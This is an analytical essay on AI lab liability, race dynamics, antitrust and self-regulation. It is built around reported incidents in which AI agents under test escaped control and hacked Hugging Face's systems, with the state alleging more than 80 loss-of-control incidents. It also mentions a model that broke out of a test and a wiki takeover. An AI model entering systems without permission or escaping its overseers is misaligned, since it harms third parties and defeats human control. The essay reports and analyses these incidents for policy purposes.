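In late 2026, it was still uncertain how likely a lab was to pay for what its agents do. Stan (2026) wrote in early August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that "the law has no clear answer". At the end of September, Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. So when Zuckerberg refers to "significant liability", he is partly predicting what judges will decide.

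At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman proposed a licensing agency, Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed that people harmed by generative AI could take their case to court, according to the transcript in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). Three years later, the main cases over the Hugging Face break-in rely on state law.

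Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing law is enough to act on. In Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), she calls for the authorities to enforce it more aggressively against AI companies. Huang also pointed to existing law, but he was arguing against adding to it.

California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). In an ordinary negligence claim, a plaintiff still has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

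Much then depends on whether the company could have foreseen what happened. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see attacks by AI agents as foreseeable, and will expect companies that use agents to have reasonable protections. If so, the July break-in makes the next case easier for the plaintiff to win, which could give every lab more reason to be safe, including labs that have had no incident.

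The case that Lotz describes came first. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, about ten weeks after the break-in. It alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that employees or officers caused this knowingly or through "willful blindness". LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It also accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is the problem Pigou described. The group wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers rather than a large payment. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

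State officials had acted earlier. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led a coalition of 15 states that told OpenAI to stop the tests behind the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena on 24 August. Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

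California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, covers how OpenAI works in the most detail. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

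The claims in California's suit are allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The penalty could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua reports that California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. It also reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one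 violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which would directly weaken the incentive to release early.

California and LASST most want a judge to tell OpenAI how to behave, though. That makes these suits an odd substitute for regulation, because a court that orders a lab to change how it tests its models is setting a safety rule for one company after something has gone wrong.

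The lawsuits may also discourage the openness that Altman asked for at Dreamforce. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those 80-odd incidents, and Johnson reports that the state also complained that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents. Whether or not these allegations are fair, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to record and publish less. Liability works better if someone outside the company can find out about incidents even when the company doesn't disclose them.

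Lawsuits are also slow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told Hawley in 2023 that litigation "can take a decade or more". The suits over Hugging Face were filed quickly, but resolving a case takes much longer than filing it, as Meta's experience with social media shows. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) notes that in August Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. So liability can cost a technology giant a lot of money, as Zuckerberg said, but Instagram had been on the market since 2010. By contrast, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its best public model within weeks of the break-in.

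Some lawmakers want to increase the threat of liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would make developers liable for unintended harm to third parties. Criminal liability would help address the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

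Others have used liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus criticises the investor Joe Lonsdale for doing this, and David Sacks for promoting the idea. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, replied that cars, planes, drugs and financial services have government standards, verification and incident investigation as well as liability. The arithmetic supports her and Marcus. Liability may be enough to make a company delay a release if the company can pay and victims can prove their case. It gives much less protection against a disaster that no company could pay for, so some check is needed before release.

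### Reputation and the share price

A company can lose customers, recruits and investors long before a judge rules, which gives defenders of the market a good answer to the complaint that courts are slow. OpenAI paused training runs and tightened its controls weeks before LASST filed its suit. Fear of regulators and genuine alarm may both have played a part, but the company cannot have been thinking only about damages.

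Investors pay attention to such failures. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called misbehaving models a real investment risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risk factors. One is that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, resulting in "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm." This disclosure gives shareholders a reason to ask what the company is doing about the risk.

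This pressure probably works faster than the courts for small, visible failures. But it depends on people finding out, and researchers had to uncover the German wiki takeover on their own. OpenAI also has no publicly traded shares whose price could fall, and Anthropic listed its shares only in November.

Part of the penalty for a lab's carelessness also falls on other companies. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business even if its own models were not to blame. A careless lab that frightens the public damages its careful rivals' reputations as well as its own, so it bears only part of the harm it causes.

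Evidence from other industries suggests that markets punish some kinds of harm much more than others. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by John Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that US companies accused of breaking environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little sign of any further loss from a damaged reputation. Karpoff and other colleagues later found that companies that misled investors about their accounts lost several times more through reputation than through legal penalties. People stop dealing with a company that has cheated them, but pollution mostly hurts somebody else, as the gym agent did.

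Investors also tend to overlook harm to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus to cover them. A prospectus is meant to describe what shareholders could lose, which in the example above is at most $1 trillion of the $10 trillion.

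A share price is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because it can stay high until one happens. If the company in the example made its 0.1% gamble a hundred times, it would have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it did, it would have earned an extra $500 billion, and its investors would probably think it had been about as cautious as it should be, even though the expected damage to society was close to $1 trillion.

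## Can one company slow down while its rivals do not?

Altman and Zuckerberg thought that a company should keep its AI safe without waiting for its rivals. Amodei thought that companies could take some precautions alone, but that slowing down would require an agreement between them. If he is right, a company that slows down alone may lose its lead and leave the public in almost as much danger as before.

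### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are building the same kind of AI, and each can be careful or fast. A careful company tests its models for longer and holds back those that fail. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If both are fast, each gets only 2, because they are more likely to cause a disaster that ruins them both. If only one is fast, it wins most of the market and gets 5, while its careful rival gets 1.

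| A company's own payoff | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 4 | 1 |
| It is fast | 5 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each choose between going fast and being careful, with these payoffs. If its rival is careful, a company gets 5 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better by 1 either way, so both companies go fast and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be careful don't solve it, because each company does better by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

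Altman answered that the people in charge care about more than winning. Suppose one company dislikes endangering the public so much that going fast lowers its payoff by 2. It now gets 3 by going fast against a careful rival and 0 by going fast against a fast one, so it stays careful in both cases. The company sincerely promises to be careful and keeps its promise, but this doesn't change its rival's payoffs. The rival still goes fast and gets 5, while the careful company gets 1.

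How much the public gains then depends on the kind of danger. Any lab can have an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, so if one of two labs is careful, that might prevent about half of such accidents. But if the danger is a model that escapes human control for good, one fast lab is enough to build it.

If both companies had the same scruples, both would be careful and get 4 without any agreement. Altman and Zuckerberg could therefore be right, provided that every frontier company has a reason to be careful, whether conscience, customers or the courts, that outweighs the gain from racing. If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rose from 5 to 8, a company with scruples would get 6 by racing and 4 by being careful, so it would race. A lab that believes superintelligence is close may expect a similarly large gain.

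### When each company would slow down if the other did

A small change to the payoffs makes the problem much easier. Suppose a fast company gets only 3 against a careful rival, because a disaster could wipe out its winnings. A company now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful (4 against 3) and fast if its rival is fast (2 against 1). This is called an assurance game, and it can settle with both companies careful or both fast. A company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. It needs good evidence of what the rival is doing, but it doesn't need a way to punish the rival.

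In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh derive a similar contrast from a single model, in which developing AI further raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company keeps going whatever its rival does when that risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if its rival stops and keep going if its rival keeps going. Companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree about whether to stop if the other does.

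Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Somebody asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers could come from companies in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games a company would rather have everyone careful than everyone fast. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and few executives would admit that they would.

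Altman objected to such conditions. According to TMTPost, he told Benioff that companies are part of the problem if they promise to be responsible only when others are, and that the public wants an unconditional commitment. This criticism doesn't fit Amodei's whole position, because Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei also told the Dreamforce audience that his company should improve its own practices first, "then let's organize the rest of the industry", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026).

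The two men disagree less than they seem to, because some precautions slow a lab down much less than others. A lab can isolate its tests properly and let evaluators in without falling far behind, but it could lose the lead if it stopped training stronger models for a year. Zuckerberg wrote, correctly, that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions", and Meta's delay of its Muse agent shows that a company can hold back a product on its own. The delay is weaker evidence that a company would slow the research behind its products while its rivals carried on.

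In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### Racing to the precipice

Real companies can be more or less careful, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in a model where *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*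 and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

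*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half as much enmity, it falls to zero.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

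The same model offers Altman some support that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's, but one commits to full safety and its rival knows this. The rival can now get ahead with smaller cuts to its precautions. If it chooses safety level *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

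An unconditional promise can therefore make a rival more careful without binding it. The two-company game doesn't show this effect because the rival can only be careful or fast. However, once the rival has become more careful, the team that made the promise would do better by secretly cutting its own precautions. The promise works only if the rival is sure that the team will keep it, and nothing prevents OpenAI from dropping Altman's promise.

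### What the race models leave out

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race happens once, the winner takes everything, and no team can respond to what another does. Later authors have questioned both the payoffs and the assumption that teams can't respond to each other.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, because it increases several catastrophic risks, makes opponents more likely to race and probably wins less than its supporters expect. In the two-company game, this would mean that the 5 for racing ahead is too high. If the true figure is below 4, the companies are in an assurance game. The order of the numbers determines which of the two games they are in, and the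 paper warns against reading much into the numbers in such tables beyond that order.

People also race for reasons that these payoffs don't capture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to the chooser's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk. The volunteers were not chief executives, and they risked only their own winnings. But if executives react to each other in the same way, one lab's visible restraint or haste could influence the others.

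A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), cites Amodei's essay and models how companies respond to each other over time. Each company can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster. If that risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can end up either racing or matching their speed to that of safety research.

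In their example of the middle range, two companies that start level get 0.40 each by pacing together and about 0.34 each by racing. A company with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it races against a rival that always races. If it slows down alone until the rival catches up and then resumes, it gets 0.3396, or about 1.5% less. The loss is small, but a company that cares only about profit won't accept it unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

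Pacing also becomes harder if companies can hide their progress until they release a model, because a company can then build a lead before its rivals notice. Labs do have unreleased models, as OpenAI showed when it disclosed the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by revealing a lab's progress before release.

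This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information is dangerous. But the teams in their model can't respond to one another, so a team that learns how close its rival is can only take more risk. When companies can respond, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too. Openness can still backfire, though. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that quick detection may tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Evaluators might avoid some of these problems by confirming that a lab is within an agreed limit without publishing how capable its models are.

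### The joint standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already working on common standards when Chris Lehane of OpenAI spoke about the work in the week before Dreamforce. They had been doing so for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the work to a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

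The labs originally wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Wallstreetcn summary of reporting by The Information. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

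In late September, the three labs were planning to set up the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Its planned tasks, as 李 lists them, were:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
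- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they had already made
- accrediting independent auditors

At that point SAFA had no chief executive, settled membership or standards of its own. The working group had listed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet contacted some of them. It also hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December, so the effort Lehane announced had produced a detailed plan but no known rules that labs had to follow.

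SAFA could still help in an assurance game. Common rules for testing and reporting would help each lab see whether the others were being careful, and an accredited auditor would be more convincing than a rival's word. But none of the four tasks limits how quickly a lab may develop stronger models, and such a limit was the most contentious part of Amodei's plan. The organisers also didn't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first, although the standards could cover those companies' models later if the models became capable enough.

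FINRA has authority that SAFA would lack. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A lab could presumably leave SAFA whenever the standards became too expensive. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA will be powerful enough to keep out competitors, especially developers of open models who had no say in its rules.

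### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

US antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself but restricts agreements between competitors. Normally this is good for the public. Two petrol stations would both earn more if they kept their prices high, but neither can rely on the other to do it, so customers pay less. In effect, the law deliberately keeps competitors in a prisoner's dilemma. This becomes a problem when companies compete by taking fewer precautions.

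A good motive may not make an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not claim that competition itself was harmful. Courts are usually more tolerant of technical standards, which can help customers by making products safer. An agreement on how to test a model is therefore probably much easier to defend than one to delay the release of better models.

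Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, writing that the government need not take part in the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Lehane also saw no need for an exemption. Both companies may be right about different kinds of conversations. The labs can probably discuss tests and incident reports under existing law, but agreeing to limit the pace of development would be much riskier legally.

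On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They filed in a federal court in California on behalf of other subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the statements their leaders published on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July employee statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

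The plaintiffs agree with Altman and Zuckerberg on whether companies should act alone. According to Huamani, they don't object to each company deciding for itself to slow down, but they say the law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says he also worries about safety and fears AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control it.

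The suit's obvious weakness is that the plaintiffs will have to show that Altman, Musk and Hassabis formed an agreement by publicly endorsing an essay. Saying "I agree with Dario" does not set a timetable for slowing down. But even a weak suit can make company lawyers nervous about the detailed talks needed to make those endorsements useful.

Regulators could ease that worry with guidance on which talks they consider acceptable. But guidance would protect the labs less than an exemption from Congress, because private plaintiffs can sue even when the government does not.

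### Chinese and open-weight models

Even if the American labs agreed to slow down and the courts allowed it, they would still have competitors outside the agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably never close to the frontier, but the least cautious of the capable ones could determine what happens to everyone else.

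Open-weight models are especially hard to cover in a slowdown. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can't take the model back if it turns out to be dangerous. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, compared with 36.5% for American models, according to Hugging Face figures cited by TMTPost. Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, but Altman told Benioff that open models capable of serious damage were not far off. He still thought the industry should not stop them.

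Amodei had accepted that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds something similar in its models. Even when the companies end up pacing themselves, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or pause. The leader therefore has some time to work on safety, but once the other company has caught up, both have to hold back.

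Amodei hoped for one or two extra years of safety research. By his own reasoning, the American labs could take that time only if they led the Chinese labs by at least that long, or if the Chinese labs slowed down too.

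## Why do critics say the companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves?

Even if the labs could agree on a safe pace, they would still be choosing it themselves, and people with very different backgrounds objected to that in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making the decisions about AI, Martin reports. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, said the public could not trust tech oligarchs to regulate themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind today's models, also opposed leaving oversight to the industry.

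Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned from inside the industry that leaving it unregulated meant "rolling dice with immense risks". He had already made his case on American public radio that morning, so he was not simply answering Altman. In *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, he told Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) that slowing AI is a "collective action problem", of which the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. A month later he was still calling for robust regulation, and he said that Trump opposed the idea but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

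Sanders returned to the subject in October, after Altman told Politico that people would have to accept "some bad things" from AI. Sanders asked whether Altman meant a global financial crisis or mass extinction. "Let's not wait to find out," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* (2026). "Pause advanced AI NOW!" This was unfair to Altman, who had said that regulation should guard against catastrophes, though he had not said who would decide which bad things are acceptable.

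The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) found neither side credible. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, he attacked Altman and Huang for their reassurances and Sanders for rating the danger of AI as "probably greater" than that of nuclear war. He wrote that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the evidence for this includes two destroyed cities and a known stock of warheads. He doubted that AI would ever attack people on its own. Even if criminals used it to cause something as bad as Covid-19, which he says killed between 19 and 36 million people, the toll would be about a tenth of a nuclear war's. He still wanted federal regulation, so the case against self-regulation does not depend on believing that AI may kill everyone.

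### How the press covered the dispute

Much of the international coverage came from the BBC and Bloomberg. *Por qué el jefe de OpenAI pide que confiemos en la empresas* (2026), in Argentina's La Nación, is a reprint from BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service. It reports that critics do not trust companies to regulate themselves, as does a story in Pakistan's The News International whose wording follows the BBC's. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026) has almost the same headline as Bloomberg's story and is probably a version of it. The number of headlines therefore doesn't show how many reporters looked into the matter themselves.

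In a 17 September editorial, The Irish Times (2026) called for a pause and an international agreement on regulation because the industry cannot set its own rules. In April, before Altman made his case, an editorial in The Irish Times (2026) had already called self-regulation "a dangerous myth" and compared AI with an unregulated financial sector. Irish readers who lived through the 2008 banking collapse would have understood the comparison.

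According to 赵, Altman told Benioff that he was also disappointed with press coverage of AI safety. Several reports of that conversation probably linked his line about the world being "right to be afraid" to the wrong remark.

### Nobody elected the people in charge

Sanders objected to who makes the decisions, on three premises. The first is that frontier labs expose everyone to a serious risk. The second is that nobody should impose such a risk on other people without their agreement, or the agreement of somebody who answers to them. The third is that the public cannot remove the heads of the labs, who answer to directors and investors. If all three are true, the executives have no right to decide alone, however well they decide, just as a surgeon has no right to operate without a patient's permission, even if the operation succeeds.

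None of these premises concerns motives, so the objection would stand even if every executive were sincere. Altman seems to accept most of it. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from the labs. He had been blunter a couple of weeks earlier, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*: "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies."

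These statements are hard to reconcile with his appeal at Dreamforce to trust the companies' judgement. His tone had also changed since *Our principles*, where he wrote, "We will not get everything right." In September he said, "We will get it right."

The companies can reply that they have not taken power from anybody by building what the law allows, and that elected politicians have had the chance to regulate them. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Congress did not create one. American voters also elected a president who calls fears about AI safety a hoax.

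That is a good answer to the charge that the labs have seized control, but it doesn't establish that the public has agreed to the risk. Congress has not examined the danger and decided to accept it. The News International blames the lack of legislation on disagreement within both parties. Most of the people exposed to the risk also live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress.

In July, Altman called for a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent experts and others, which would set standards and assess the risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), countries and companies would get access to the technology if they took part and followed the rules. The forum would give other governments some say and a reason to comply. However, a country that stayed out would face the same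 risks without any say, and the United States would lead a body that judges mostly American companies.

Altman also believes that spreading AI widely gives people power over it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Wide access protects people against a company keeping the best models for itself, but using ChatGPT gives a person no more influence over whether OpenAI trains its next model. Sanders wants to take that decision away from the companies.

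OpenAI has used a version of Sanders's argument against a competitor. In April its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story relied on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called this a caricature. Even if he is right, the three premises apply to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

### Judges in their own case

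Marcus was more concerned about money. He wrote that OpenAI is burning cash and needs more, and that it has already shown it will compromise on safety for publicity and market share. His example was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it was harder to monitor than the previous model. "We might as well start asking cigarette companies to make their own safety decisions," he concluded. He also recalled an interview from about three years earlier in which a Bloomberg reporter asked Altman why people should trust somebody with so much power, and Altman answered, "You shouldn't."

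Nobody can directly measure whether a model is safe enough, so someone has to judge from incomplete evidence. At a frontier lab, the people who make that judgement earn more if they decide the model is safe enough. The critics' objection also assumes that a financial interest distorts people's judgement. Altman would presumably deny that it distorts his.

An experiment that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) suggests that he might not notice. The researchers gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a real traffic accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked each to predict how much a judge had awarded, on a scale up to $100,000. They paid a bonus for accurate predictions, so the volunteers had no reason to exaggerate. The plaintiffs still guessed about $14,500 higher than the defendants. Pairs settled much more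 often when they learned their roles only after reading the file, which suggests that the bias affects how people read evidence.

An executive who reads a safety report already knows which conclusion the company needs. The experiment used small sums and amateurs, and a lab chief who fears for his own family's lives also has a strong interest in caution. But the volunteers were biased even though they were honest, so the objection holds even if every executive is sincere. It would fail only if the executives were also impartial, which is a much more demanding standard.

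Huang replied that safety is an "engineering problem" and that AI companies, rather than outside forces, should decide whether to release new versions. No official knows as much about an unreleased model as the people who trained it. That is a reason to listen to them before deciding, but it doesn't justify letting them decide, just as a court hears from engineers when a bridge collapses without asking those who built it for the verdict.

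A better reply is that outsiders are biased too. The public blames a regulator for a disaster it allowed but hardly ever for a medicine that arrived late, so officials may refuse approval too often. In *Our principles*, Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to publish because it could not tell how they would affect society. He now calls that a "misplaced worry". A regulator with the same worry might have written a rule that stayed in force after the evidence no longer supported it. Whoever decides should therefore have little to gain from either answer, and should have to review old decisions as new evidence comes in.

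Some of the critics also have a stake in the debate. Clark's employer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public when he spoke. But he was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic too, so his criticism deserves more weight than an ordinary attack on a rival, unless the rules would hurt Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer column, disclosed in it that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

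### Promises that outsiders cannot check

To know whether OpenAI was keeping Altman's promise to slow down or stop, an outsider would need access to its test results, incident logs and unreleased models. OpenAI holds all of these and decides what to publish. Outsiders could therefore be unable to tell a careful lab from a careless one that made the same promise, at least until something went wrong.

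A sincere executive cannot prove that he is sincere, and he may also be wrong about his own company. Staff can misread a warning or fail to pass it on, and the makers of these models admit that they don't fully understand them. The objection therefore applies even to sincere executives, but they should find it easy to deal with, since an honest company has much to gain from letting somebody check.

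Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit as British prime minister in 2023, but by late 2025 he believed that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", as he told Olson (2025) in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*. He said that companies such as OpenAI were working well with security researchers in London, who tested their models for possible harms. By then Sunak had become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, though he said he would give the pay to charity.

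Voluntary testing of this kind has advantages. It started years before any American law could have required it, and testers who work with the companies may learn more than inspectors the companies resent. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, because a full account of how a model broke out of a test could help somebody repeat the attack. A trusted tester can see such details without publishing them.

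Testing by volunteers is weak because a company can usually choose what it shows them and can end the arrangement when their findings become embarrassing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would solve the first problem, but would solve the second only if the company could not dismiss them. A contract could provide some of that protection, so the labs could meet most of this objection without waiting for a law. Even then, an evaluator who finds that a company has broken its promise has no power to make it stop.

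### Could voluntary rules delay binding ones?

Some critics suspect that voluntary rules are a way to avoid laws. They reason that legislators have little time and act mainly when a problem looks urgent. If companies appear to be dealing with the problem themselves, it looks less urgent, and the companies are left with rules they can rewrite whenever they like.

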